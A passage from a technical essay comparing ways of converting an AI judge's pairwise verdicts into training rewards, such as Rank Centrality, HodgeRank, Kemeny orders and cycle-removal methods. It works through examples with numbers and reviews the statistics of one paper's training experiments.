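- If all responses have the same number of wins and the same number of losses, they get equal scores.
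- Adding extra comparisons that each pair splits evenly doesn't disturb that equality.
- Multiplying a response's losses to every opponent by a constant divides its score, relative to the others, by the same constant.

The third condition is the hardest to justify for AI feedback. It specifies how losses count, and no condition does the same for wins, so it builds in the asymmetry that separates A from B.

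Slutzki and Volij also show how the scores depend on responses that nobody would choose. If the software removes a response and divides its wins among the responses that beat it, the relative scores of the rest stay the same. Removing C from the running example this way gives A and B half a win each over D, and A, B and D keep their ratio of 4 to 3 to 2. If the software simply deletes C, then A, B and D tie, so A's lead over B comes entirely from C.

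Copies of D also affect the result. With a second copy that ties with the first, B leads and A's advantage falls from 1.34 to 0.50. With a third copy, A is still second, although counting wins would by then rank A below C.

### Small changes to the walk

Rank Centrality's walk stays at the current response when the software picks one that lost to it. In a close variant, the walk always moves to a response picked at random from those that beat the current one. Slutzki and Volij call the resulting scores "invariant", and search engines have used versions of them to rank web pages. In the running example, A and D tie for first with 4/13 each, B gets 3/13 and C gets 2/13. The advantages are 0.90 for A and D, −0.30 for B and −1.51 for C. Training would encourage the most cautious response as strongly as the most helpful one, and discourage the all-rounder.

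D does so well because this variant ignores the number of losses. Every visit to A leads straight to D, and D's second loss doesn't make the walk leave D any sooner. Slutzki and Volij argue that this suits web pages but not tournaments, because a page can link to another without receiving fewer links itself, while one side's win in a tournament is the other's loss.

The direction of the walk matters even more. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with Rank Centrality as one of their comparison methods, and in their printed pseudocode the walk moves from winners to losers. On a clear ranking of four responses with very little smoothing, this would give the worst response a score of 0.48 and the best 0.12, so training would encourage the worst one most. The trained model ended slightly above its starting score overall, which suggests that the mistake is only in the printed pseudocode.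 Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would still need to reverse the walk.

A random walk can also replace the reward step. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) uses a method inspired by spectral ranking to train a model directly on pairwise preferences.

### When one response beats all the rest

When a group has a Condorcet winner and each pair is judged once, Rank Centrality gives the winner a score of 1 and every other response 0. This happens because the walk eventually reaches the winner and can never leave, since no response beat it. Training therefore discourages the second-best response as much as the worst. In a group of four, the advantages are 1.73 for the winner and −0.58 for each of the others. In a group of eight, they are 2.65 and −0.38.

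This affects far more groups than cycles do. Qwen3-32B's cycle rate in groups of four was only 6.7%, and a group without ties or cycles always has a Condorcet winner. A cycle can make the training signal more informative. If all four responses belong to one cycle, their scores are always 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which produce the same evenly spaced advantages as net wins on a clear ranking.

As a result, a single error can have a large effect. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D. If the judge wrongly prefers B to A, A's advantage falls from 1.73 to −0.58, whereas with net wins it would fall from 1.34 to 0.45. A and B are the two best responses, so this comparison may well be one of the closest. If the judge instead wrongly prefers D to A, the advantages of A and D change by 0.39 and 0.13, while B's rises by 1.02 and C's falls by 0.76, even though neither B nor C was in the misjudged comparison.

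Negahban and colleagues offer a remedy, which is to add a smoothing constant ε to the vote counts on both sides of each pair. The chance of moving to j, once the software has picked it, becomes

(votes for j over i + ε) / (all votes on the pair + 2ε)

They suggest ε = 1 when there is no better guide. With a single verdict, the walk then moves towards the winner of a pair with probability 2/3 and towards the loser with probability 1/3, so it can no longer get stuck. For a clear ranking of four, the constant largely determines how training treats the second response:

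| Smoothing constant | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | 1.72 | −0.38 | −0.63 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.97 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.17 | −0.61 | −1.10 |
| Net wins, for comparison | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Training discourages the second-best response when the smoothing constant ε is below 0.5 and encourages it when ε is above 0.5. As ε grows, the advantages approach those that net wins would give, and the extra credit for beating strong opponents shrinks. In the running example with ε = 1, A's advantage is 1.15 and B's is 0.82, much closer to a tie than without smoothing. The constant therefore determines how much the method differs from counting wins, even though it looks like a numerical safeguard. In their listing, Liu, Zhang and colleagues say only that the constant is small.

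Smoothing also matters when some responses have few comparisons. Negahban and colleagues ranked 83 drivers from the 2002 NASCAR motor-racing season. Without smoothing, P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett took the top two places, though each had entered only one race and finished well. Few drivers had beaten them, so the random walk rarely moved away from them.

Ties cause a different problem. If two undefeated responses tie and the software records no arrow between them, the walk can get stuck at either one, so their scores depend on where it started. Slutzki and Volij avoid all of these cases by defining scores only within individual looped clusters, like those in the ELSPR filter. The arrows between clusters then give an order, but they don't determine how large the gaps in reward should be.

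### HodgeRank

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, fit scores by least squares instead of using a walk. Let Y(i, j) be 1 if i beat j, −1 if it lost and 0 if they tied. HodgeRank looks for scores whose differences come as close as possible to these values, by minimising

sum over all compared pairs of (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j))²

The method treats whatever the score differences can't reproduce as a cyclic remainder. Jiang and colleagues present the size of this remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They don't assume the remainder consists of errors.

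When the judge has compared every pair, the solution is very simple. At the minimum, a small change to s(i) no longer improves the fit, so the errors in the pairs that include i must add up to zero:

sum over j of (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j)) = 0

Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the scores can be set to add up to zero. The s terms then add up to (n − 1) · s(i) + s(i), or n · s(i), which leaves

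s(i) = net wins(i) / n

In the running example, A and B each get 0.25, and C and D each get −0.25. The advantage formula removes the division by n, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as for net wins. Win rate also gives these advantages if a tie counts as half a win, because it then equals 1/2 + net wins / (2(n − 1)). If several criteria vote the same number of times on every pair, the same argument gives the Borda order.

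Liu, Zhang and colleagues list HodgeRank and win rate as separate methods, but their HodgeRank compares all pairs and sets ties to zero. Unless their win rate treats ties differently, the two methods give identical training signals, and any difference between their results is due to chance.

The remainder contains information that win rate lacks. For a full group of four without ties, the squared values of Y add up to 6, and the remainder accounts for 1 plus twice the number of cyclic triples. The running example has two cyclic triples, so the remainder accounts for 5 of the 6. Even a perfect ranking leaves a remainder of 1, because its scores can't be one point apart for every pair at once. When verdicts are single wins and losses, the certificate therefore gives the same information as a count of cyclic triples.

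HodgeRank also gives smaller scores when cycles dominate. Their standard deviation is 0.25 in the running example and 0.56 for a clear ranking. The smaller scores would be a sensible way to train less on unreliable groups, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes this difference. A developer who wanted to keep it would have to weight each prompt separately.

HodgeRank differs from counting net wins when comparisons are missing. Suppose the judge compares B with each of the other responses and skips the remaining pairs. A beats B, and B beats C and D, so A and B have one net win each. HodgeRank puts A one point above B, and B one point above C and D, because it takes into account that A's win was over B. It also gives more weight to pairs with more votes. When pairs are missing, a loop of four responses may contain no complete triple, as in the ring of comparisons from *Nemotron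 3 Nano*. Jiang and colleagues show how to separate these longer loops from cyclic triples.

### Accuracy guarantees

The case for Rank Centrality as an estimate of quality depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Give each response a weight w(i) = exp(r(i)), where r is its Bradley-Terry score. The chance that j beats i is then w(j) / (w(i) + w(j)). If the walk's scores are proportional to the weights, the traffic from i to j is proportional to

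w(i) · w(j) / (w(i) + w(j))

and the traffic from j to i is exactly the same, so the scores are in balance. With enough votes, Rank Centrality therefore recovers the true weights.

Rank Centrality recovers the Bradley-Terry weights, which are the exponentials of the scores a reward model would give. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and the second-ranked response's advantage falls from 0.45 to −0.05. Taking logarithms of the shares would restore the original spacing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues take logarithms of the strengths they get from a maximum-likelihood fit but use the Rank Centrality scores as they are, so their comparison of the two methods also compares two ways of spacing the rewards.

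Negahban and colleagues prove a limit on the error when votes are finite. If every pair gets k votes, the relative error is at most

C · b^(5/2) / ξ · √(log n / (k(n − 1)))

where b is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, ξ measures how well the comparisons connect the responses, and C is a constant of at least 8. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. For large sets with randomly chosen pairs, the number of comparisons required is close to the minimum that any method could need.

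The theorem is of very little use for training groups. With eight responses, its conditions require at least 104 votes on every pair even if all eight are equally good, and more than 15,000 if the best leads the worst by one Bradley-Terry point. An AI judge that gives one verdict per pair provides far too few.

The experiments are more encouraging, at least for large collections. In simulations with 400 items that followed the Bradley-Terry model, Rank Centrality was about as accurate as a maximum-likelihood fit. Four similar walks, including the kind that always moves, still had substantial error no matter how many votes each pair received. On a *Washington Post* poll about 67 political figures and groups, randomly deleting comparisons changed the Rank Centrality order less than it changed the Borda order. These results make Rank Centrality a reasonable choice for a large dataset with missing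 comparisons, which is a different problem from scoring a small group in which every pair has been compared.

Much less is guaranteed when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, as it must be if the majority's preferences contain a cycle. Negahban and colleagues cite work by Rajkumar and Agarwal, among others, that doesn't assume the model and finds that many ranking methods fail a test of consistency. Even without a cycle, Rank Centrality can fail to rank the Condorcet winner first. In the five-vote example from the section on Kemeny's method (two votes for X, Y, Z and three for Z, X, Y), Z is the Condorcet winner, but the balance equation gives X a score of 13/28 and Z only 12/28, because X beats Y unanimously. Collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't change this. If the software first reduces the votes to majority verdicts, Z is undefeated and gets the whole score.

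*Paired comparisons analysis* tests ranking methods, including fair bets and least squares, against a list of desirable properties. It finds that a maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley-Terry model is among the best performers. That fit also treats wins and losses symmetrically, so asking the judge for the worse response instead of the better one would reverse its ranking.

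## Where do the methods disagree, and about which responses?

In the running example, the methods disagree most about D, the cautious response, because they give different weight to its only win, which was over A. Topological Consensus Rewards discards that win if the software takes A first, while Rank Centrality gives it extra weight. The table shows the advantages that result from the six majority verdicts:

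| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological Consensus Rewards, A taken first | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| The same, averaged over random tie-breaks | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.66 | −0.98 |
| Copeland score, net wins or HodgeRank | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rank Centrality, no smoothing | 1.34 | 0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 |

Training would discourage D almost three times as strongly in the first row as in the last. It would discourage C, the response nobody would choose, about twice as strongly under Rank Centrality as under Topological Consensus Rewards with A taken first.

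The methods disagree less about first place. *Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein) compares methods on a tournament with exactly these arrows. Slater's rule and the random walk both choose A alone, while counting wins chooses both A and B. A developer who wanted only one response to imitate would therefore get A from the first two methods and either A or B from the third.

The Kendall-Wei method scores each response by adding up the scores of the responses it beat, and repeats this until the proportions between scores settle. In the running example, the advantages come to 1.21, 0.57, −1.45 and −0.34, so Kendall-Wei, like Rank Centrality, is lenient towards D.

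### Four responses, four patterns

Without ties, four responses can form only four kinds of tournament, and three of them contain a cycle. The table lists the advantages from the top of the Kemeny order to the bottom, assuming that Topological Consensus Rewards finds the smallest set of deletions:

| Pattern | Net wins or HodgeRank | Topological Consensus Rewards | Rank Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
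| Clear ranking | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One response beats a cycle of three | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| A cycle of three beats one response | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 1.07, 0.53, 0, −1.60 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| All four in one cycle | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | 1.34, 0.45, −1.34, −0.45 |

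The first two patterns have a Condorcet winner, and every method puts it first. In the second and third patterns, net wins and Rank Centrality agree completely. Topological Consensus Rewards differs from them because it has to cut the cycle somewhere, so it places three responses with equivalent records up to 1.07 apart. The last pattern, from the running example, is the only one where the methods disagree about responses that really differ.

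That pattern may be fairly rare. Three single errors can turn a clear ranking into a cycle, and each produces a different cyclic pattern. If cycles come from rare random errors that are equally likely on every pair, about a third of cyclic groups will have the same pattern as the running example. Qwen3-32B produced a cycle in 6.7% of its groups, so the pattern would appear in about 2% of all groups. If every verdict were a coin flip, the pattern would make up 60% of cyclic groups.

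In groups with a clear ranking, there is no cycle to cut, but Rank Centrality still treats the second-best response differently than the other methods do. How a method spaces the responses can therefore matter more than where it cuts a cycle.

As a rough calculation, suppose every group contains one cautious response. If it took D's place in the 2% of groups that look like the running example, Topological Consensus Rewards would give it an advantage 0.82 lower than Rank Centrality would in those groups, or about 0.02 lower averaged over all groups. If it came second in the 93% of groups without a cycle, Topological Consensus Rewards would give it an advantage 1.02 higher in those groups, or 0.96 higher averaged over all groups. Smoothing would shrink the second difference, and neither calculation allows for ties.

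Ties add many more patterns. Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured a tie rate of about 8%, at which around 39% of groups of four would contain at least one tie if ties were independent. Net wins, HodgeRank and Topological Consensus Rewards with the Eades procedure still give identical advantages whenever there is no cycle, because the procedure has nothing to delete.

### Larger groups

Larger groups leave more room for disagreement, because cycles become more common and there are more kinds of tournament (6,880 for eight responses). *Bounds on the disparity and separation of tournament solutions* (2015) measures disagreement between two methods by the size of the smallest tournament in which they choose different sets of winners, and the size of the smallest in which those sets don't overlap. Counting wins and Slater's rule already choose different sets with four responses in the running example,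 though both sets include A.

With six responses, the two methods can choose entirely different winners. Suppose that P, Q, R, S, T and U form a clear ranking in that order, except that T and U both beat P. P has three wins and Q has four, so counting wins puts Q first. The Kemeny order keeps P first, because that contradicts only two verdicts and every other order contradicts at least three. The advantages are:

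| Method | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Kemeny order, remaining net wins | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.77 | −1.55 |
| Eades procedure, S taken at the tie | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 0 | −0.42 | −1.26 |
| Net wins | 0.52 | 1.57 | 0.52 | −0.52 | −0.52 | −1.57 |
| Rank Centrality, no smoothing | 0.94 | 1.75 | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.47 | −0.88 |

The largest disagreement is between the exact search and its fast approximation, the Eades procedure. The Eades procedure puts Q first because Q has the best record, and P falls with each later step until it comes last. P's advantage is 1.16 with the exact search and −0.84 with the Eades procedure, so the first would train the model toward P and the second away from it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues have described both methods as their ordering step.

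Rank Centrality ranks U above S, although U has one win and S has two, because U's win was over P. In the exact Kemeny row, the order puts P first, but P and Q tie on score because they have the same net wins after the software deletes P's two losses. A pipeline that picks one response from the order would train the model to copy P, while one that trains on the scores would encourage P and Q equally.

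In a group of eight, three such upsets are enough for the Kemeny order to put a response with four wins above one with six.

### How far apart can the orders be?

Charon and Hudry (2011), in *Maximum Distance Between Slater Orders and Copeland Orders of Tournaments*, work out the largest number of pairs on which a Slater order and a Copeland order can disagree. For an odd number of responses, it is every pair. Ties in the win counts can produce this result. In a cycle of three, each response has one win, so any order is consistent with the win counts, including the reverse of a Slater order. GRPO would give the three tied responses the same advantage, so no reversal would occur.

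When there is only one Slater order, the maximum disagreement is two of the six pairs for four responses and 16 of the 28 pairs for eight. The running example reaches the four-response maximum if the software breaks both ties the wrong way and returns B, A, D, C.

*Pairwise ranking* (Tran, 2011) contains the strongest result about disagreement. It covers three methods: HodgeRank; the principal eigenvector, which is related to the random-walk methods; and the tropical eigenvector, a limiting case of the principal eigenvector in which the largest differences dominate. Tran proves that for any two of these methods and any two orders of four or more items, some set of comparisons makes the first method return the first order and the second method return the second.

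HodgeRank and the tropical eigenvector can produce any pair of rankings from the same comparisons. The proof starts with comparisons whose inconsistencies cancel out under HodgeRank, so every item gets the same score, while the tropical eigenvector gives a clear ranking. It then adds very small, perfectly consistent differences that favor a chosen order. These differences determine HodgeRank's ranking, because its scores were all equal before, but they are too small to change the tropical eigenvector's ranking. Since the order can be chosen freely and the items can be renamed, this construction gives every pair of rankings.

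The methods can disagree even when the comparisons look ordinary. Tran gives an example with four items, none rated more than 1.57 times as good as another. HodgeRank and the principal eigenvector rank them 3, 4, 1, 2, while the tropical eigenvector ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. A standard index of inconsistency is 0.07 for these comparisons, below the usual warning level of 0.1, so a developer relying on it would not expect a problem.

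The theorem applies to graded comparisons, which record how much better one item is than another. It can't hold in the same form for single verdicts, because four responses then allow only four patterns. The theorem would be relevant if a judge reported the strength of each preference. With three items, all three methods agree.

Vote counts also give each verdict a margin. *p-orderings* (2025) places Slater's rule, Kemeny's method and ranked pairs in one family, with ranked pairs as the member for large p. A simple way to connect them is to raise the margin of each overridden verdict to the power p and minimise the total. Setting p = 0 gives Slater's rule, and p = 1 gives Kemeny's method. As p grows, the largest margins dominate the total.

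In the nine-vote example used earlier for ranked pairs, a modest increase in p, which gives large majorities more weight, moves the most helpful response, A, from first place to last. D beat A by five votes, and A beat B and C by three votes each. Keeping A first overrides D's win, for a penalty of 5^p. Moving A to the end overrides A's two wins, for a penalty of 2 · 3^p, which is the smaller of the two when p exceeds about 1.36.

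### Limits on disagreement

Other theorems limit how much the choice can matter. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that sorting by wins contradicts at most five times as many verdicts as the best possible order. The same limit applies to Borda count compared with Kemeny's method.

Their argument compares each response's position, counting the first place as zero, with its number of losses. In a ranking without contradictions the two are equal. In any other order, the gap for one response is at most the number of contradicted verdicts that involve it. Each contradicted verdict involves two responses, so the gaps add up to at most 2K, where K is the number of contradictions. Sorting by wins makes the total gap as small as possible, so its total is no larger than that of the best order. The positions in the two orders can therefore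 differ by at most 4K(best) in total, and moving the responses by that amount can add at most 4K(best) contradictions:

K(sorted by wins) ≤ K(best) + 4K(best) = 5K(best)

This guarantee is weak for small groups. In the running example, the best order contradicts one of the six verdicts, so the theorem limits an order by wins to five contradictions, but the worst such order has only three. Coppersmith and colleagues also show that no tie-breaking rule can improve the factor of five in general, but the smallest tournament in their construction has 45 responses, and the ratio approaches five only as the tournaments grow.

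The theorem also doesn't cover which response comes first. For responses P through U, the Kemeny order puts P first and has two contradictions. Sorting them by wins can put Q first instead, with only three contradictions.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which the top choice doesn't depend on the voting rule. The proposed system chooses between outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, using 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. It fits a model to each person's answers, combines the models into one, and applies a voting rule to the preferences the combined model predicts.

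In some voting models, every option has a typical value, and each voter's opinion is that value plus independent random noise with the same spread for every option. In these models, an option with the highest typical value provably comes first, or ties for first, under every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never ranks an option lower because a voter ranked it higher. Borda count and the Copeland score both meet these conditions.

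The proof uses a condition called swap dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that places A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the approach to weaker conditions.

In the running example, swap dominance holds only for B over C. It fails for A over B because the accuracy ranking, B, C, D, A, is one of the three votes, while the same ranking with A and B swapped is not. The theorem applies to a population whose disagreements are noise around a shared scale, and the three criteria don't share one. The human data may not either, since Chawla and colleagues found several distinct rankings in people's answers to similar questions about a runaway car. When a developer fits a single-scale model first, part of the later agreement between voting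 rules comes from the model. A small sample of votes can also contain a cycle even if the population does share a scale.

A simpler condition applies directly to verdicts. A response covers another if it beats it and also beats everything that the other beats, which Suksompong (2024), in *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*, calls a strong sign that it is better. With one verdict for every pair, none of the main methods ranks a covered response above the one that covers it:

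- **Counting wins:** the covering response always has at least one more win.
- **The Eades procedure:** the same is true among the responses still waiting at every step, so the covering response always takes the higher place.
- **Kemeny's method:** if the covered response were higher, exchanging the two would remove at least one contradiction and add none.
- **Rank Centrality:** the covering response has fewer losses and gains score from every response that the other gains from, so it can't score lower, although both can score zero.

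Ranked pairs is an exception when the software stores only the winners, as the earlier example with C in first place showed.

The main methods can therefore rank two responses in opposite orders only when each response has beaten one that the other has not. In the running example, B covers C, and this is the only pair in which one response covers the other. The methods therefore agree that B is better than C, but they may disagree about the other five pairs.

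### From graph positions to kinds of response

All of these algorithms take only wins and losses as input, so they reward a response for its position in the graph, such as the head of a chain of wins, and not for qualities of its writing.

*Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) explains a win by finding a minimal set of results that guarantees it, whatever the other results are. In the running example, A's wins over B and C and D's loss to B guarantee A at least a share of first place if the software ranks responses by their number of wins. The explanation would be the same whether A were the longest, the most flattering or the most accurate response.

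The judge and its instructions determine what position each kind of response takes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used several judge prompts. The one in their main training runs gives the most weight to factual accuracy, followed by format, clarity, engagement with the user and the handling of ambiguity. It mentions safety only in its closing instructions, and it tells the judge to fail a response that doesn't really complete the task. A cautious response like D would probably lose almost every comparison under this prompt, in which case every method would discourage it. Under another of their prompts, which puts safety first, D might beat a risky but otherwise excellent response, the kind of win Rank Centrality rewards most.

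The methods disagree less about a trait that the judge consistently prefers, such as length, because it produces no cycles. The choice of algorithm would then affect only how far apart the responses score, and so, for example, whether training encourages the second-longest response as well as the longest.

Whether a particular algorithm makes a model more cautious, wordy or agreeable therefore has to be tested. The benchmark scores that Liu, Zhang and colleagues report don't show this, because they don't separate responses by these traits. A developer could test it without training any models, by storing the judge's verdicts on a large set of prompts, running every algorithm on the same verdicts, and comparing the average advantage of refusals, long answers and answers that agree with the user. The developer should analyze groups with and without cycles separately, because otherwise a difference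 in spacing could be mistaken for an effect of cycle-breaking.

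## What happened when models were trained with different methods?

In the most complete comparison so far, Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model using seven methods for turning verdicts into rewards. Topological Consensus Rewards, which deletes verdicts to break cycles, scored highest, with 52.9 points on the main benchmark. HodgeRank, which deletes nothing, scored 52.5, and plain win rate scored 51.6. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

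### The main comparison

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, with GRPO. They used 1,000 Chinese and English queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each query, the model wrote a group of responses, Qwen3-32B compared every pair, and one of the seven methods converted the verdicts into rewards. They ran the training with five random seeds for each method.

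They then tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult coding, mathematics and writing questions. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a baseline model, so a higher score means GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answers more often.

| Method | What it does with a cycle | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.1 |
| Rank Centrality | Keeps it, with extra credit for beating strong opponents | 49.9 |
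| Random reversal | Flips randomly chosen verdicts until no cycle is left | 51.0 |
| Plackett-Luce | Keeps it and fits Bradley-Terry scores | 51.5 |
| Win rate | Keeps it and counts wins | 51.6 |
| Random removal | Deletes randomly chosen verdicts until no cycle is left | 51.6 |
| HodgeRank | Keeps it and counts net wins | 52.5 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | Deletes verdicts that contradict a greedy ranking | 52.9 |

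Random removal and random reversal are controls. Random removal did no better than leaving the cycles in place, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it matters which verdicts the software removes. They say reversal scored low because flipping a correct verdict adds a false one, which is worse than losing a correct one.

However, the two control scores may not be comparable with the rest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues released an earlier version of the paper in October 2025 with the same two scores, 51.6 and 51.0. In that version, each score was the highest a method reached at any point in two training runs. The match could be a coincidence, but if the researchers carried the old scores over, they don't follow the five-seed design.

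### Is the lead larger than chance?

Topological Consensus Rewards beat win rate by 1.3 points. Given the variation between seeds and only five runs of each method, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time even if the methods were equally good, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The lead over HodgeRank was 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

HodgeRank and win rate produce identical advantages if win rate counts a tie as half a win. In that case, they should train equally good models, and the 0.9-point difference between their scores was chance, which makes a lead of 1.3 points less impressive. Their ten runs together average 52.05. Topological Consensus Rewards leads that average by 0.85 points, or about 1.5 standard errors.

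The other possibility is that the win rate in this experiment gave no credit for ties. Suppose that one response beats the other three, the next two tie, and both of them beat the last. Counting only wins gives advantages of 1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15, while net wins (wins minus losses) give 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. At the tie rate measured for this judge, ties would affect around 39% of groups of four, far more than cycles do. Win rate would then be a poor baseline for testing cycle removal, because it would also differ from Topological Consensus Rewards in how it treats ties. HodgeRank differs from Topological Consensus Rewards only in groups that contain a cycle, so the latter's 0.4-point lead over HodgeRank would be the best estimate of the gain from removing cycles.

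The estimated benefit of removing cycles is therefore below one point in either case. A lead of 1.3 points at two standard errors implies that scores vary by roughly a point from seed to seed. With that much variation, it would take about 100 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 points, and more than 20 runs of each to detect a difference of 0.85.

### How much of the reward was different?

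Topological Consensus Rewards and HodgeRank give different advantages only in groups with a cycle, which make up 6.7% of Qwen3-32B's groups of four. In those groups, deleting the smallest set of verdicts that removes the cycles changes a response's advantage by about 0.31 on average. Averaged over all groups, the change is about 0.02. A typical advantage is about 0.9, so removing cycles changes the training signal by roughly 2%.

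Training with win rate raised the Arena-Hard score by 2.5 points, and training with Topological Consensus Rewards raised it by 3.8. If cycle removal caused the whole difference, changing 2% of the signal increased the gain by about 50%. That would be a surprisingly large effect, though it is possible because groups with cycles could be unusually misleading.

The 1.3-point lead over random removal is even harder to explain. When a group of four has only one cyclic triple, there is no reason to delete one of the three verdicts in the loop rather than another. The Eades procedure chooses between them by its tie-breaking rule, and if that rule is random, the result is the same as random removal. Leaving aside groups with tied verdicts, the two methods then differ only when all four responses belong to one cycle, which would be about 2% of groups if cycles come from rare random errors.

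Removing cycles could have a larger effect in larger groups, which are more likely to contain them. If this judge made errors at the rate that explains its cycles in groups of four, 38% of groups of eight would contain a cycle. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried groups of four to seven responses with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Their method beat win rate at every size, and both methods did best with six responses. If removing cycles caused the lead, it should tend to grow with group size, but the researchers report only that the margin varied.

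The comparison also has no row for an exact Kemeny order. We can't infer its result from the greedy approximation's, because the two methods can give a response opposite advantages, as they did for P in the six-response example. The October 2025 version describes an exhaustive search for groups of up to ten and reports a score of 52.7. That score may be for the exact order, but that version has no greedy row to compare it with.

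### Problems with two of the baselines

Rank Centrality scored 49.9, the lowest of any trained model and only 0.8 points above the untrained one. This result doesn't show that extra credit for beating strong opponents is harmful. The printed pseudocode reverses the walk. The software probably didn't, since the score rose, but a gain of 0.8 is too small to be sure. The researchers point to a public code repository, RM-Gallery. If it includes this baseline, running it on four responses with a clear ranking would show whether the software reverses the walk.

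Even with the correct direction, the spacing of the rewards could explain the result, because Rank Centrality with little smoothing discourages the second-best response in most groups. A fairer test of how the method handles cycles would keep its ranking of the responses but space the rewards evenly.

The Plackett-Luce baseline, which is the same as the Bradley-Terry model for pairwise comparisons, has a related problem. The printed algorithm uses the logarithm of each response's estimated strength as its reward. A response with no wins gets a strength of zero, which has no logarithm, and every clear ranking has such a response in last place. The software must therefore set a minimum strength or use some other fix. That choice would determine how far the last response's reward falls below the rest, and so how evenly training treats the other responses.

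### Other benchmarks

The October 2025 version gives results on two more benchmarks and for the smaller model. MT-Bench tests conversations with two turns, and WritingBench tests writing. That version calls the method Deconflicted Graph Rewards:

| Model and method | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no training | 49.0 | 7.25 | 6.86 | 7.95 |
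| Win rate | 51.4 | 7.65 | 7.23 | 8.40 |
| Elo | 51.8 | 7.83 | 6.91 | 8.39 |
| Deconflicted Graph Rewards | 52.7 | 8.00 | 7.56 | 8.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 49.0 | 6.51 | 5.53 | 7.66 |
| Win rate | 51.8 | 6.76 | 6.80 | 8.37 |
| Elo | 51.1 | 7.33 | 6.68 | 8.20 |
| Deconflicted Graph Rewards | 52.3 | 7.45 | 6.78 | 8.32 |

The new method scored highest on every measure for the larger model, but the win-rate method scored slightly higher on two of the four measures for the smaller one. A simpler method that rates each response from 1 to 10, without any comparisons, also reached 8.00 on the first turn of MT-Bench with the larger model.

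On WritingBench, training with win rate raised the larger model's score by 0.45, and removing cycles with the new method added only 0.01. The new method's lead on Arena-Hard came almost entirely from coding, where it scored 52.8 and win rate scored 48.8. On Arena-Hard's writing questions, win rate led by 0.2. Different tastes should conflict most in writing, but the treatment of cycles did not appear to matter more there.

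Each of these figures is the best score from any point in two runs, so they warrant some caution. Taking the best of many noisy scores favours methods whose results fluctuate more. It also makes training look more effective than it was, because the untrained model has no series of scores to choose from.

The two untrained models have the same Arena-Hard score, although the larger one scores clearly higher on MT-Bench. Perhaps each was compared with its own original answers. If so, the Arena-Hard scores measure improvement over the starting model and are of little use for judging which of the two models is better.

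### Different prompts and judges

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also varied the prompt given to the judge. In the October 2025 version, the new method came first with all four prompts:

| Judge prompt | Judge's accuracy | Groups with a cycle | Win rate | Elo | Deconflicted Graph Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed criteria, accuracy first | 85.7% | 6.7% | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| Safety first, look for a winner | 82.0% | 5.7% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
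| Safety first, tie when in doubt | 76.8% | 2.3% | 51.4 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Short, look for a winner | 84.2% | 6.3% | 51.2 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

The lead over win rate was 0.6 points with both the prompt that produced the most cycles and the one that produced the fewest, and 1.1 and 1.5 points with the other two. If removing cycles caused the lead, it should have been largest with the prompt that produced the most cycles.

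The researchers cite as evidence of robustness that their method's scores are uncorrelated with the cycle rate, while Elo's scores have a correlation of −0.60 with it. With only four prompts, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.95 in magnitude to be statistically significant by the usual test. None of their correlations between training scores and judge quality is close to that threshold.

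The two safety-first prompts are more useful to compare because they list the same criteria and differ mainly in how readily the judge should declare a tie. All three methods produced a better model with the tie-friendly prompt, by 0.9 to 1.8 points, although the judge was less accurate. The win-rate method scored 51.4 with that prompt, slightly above the new method's 51.1 with the other. Changing the judge's instructions may therefore help as much as repairing its verdicts afterwards, though each score again comes from the better of two runs.

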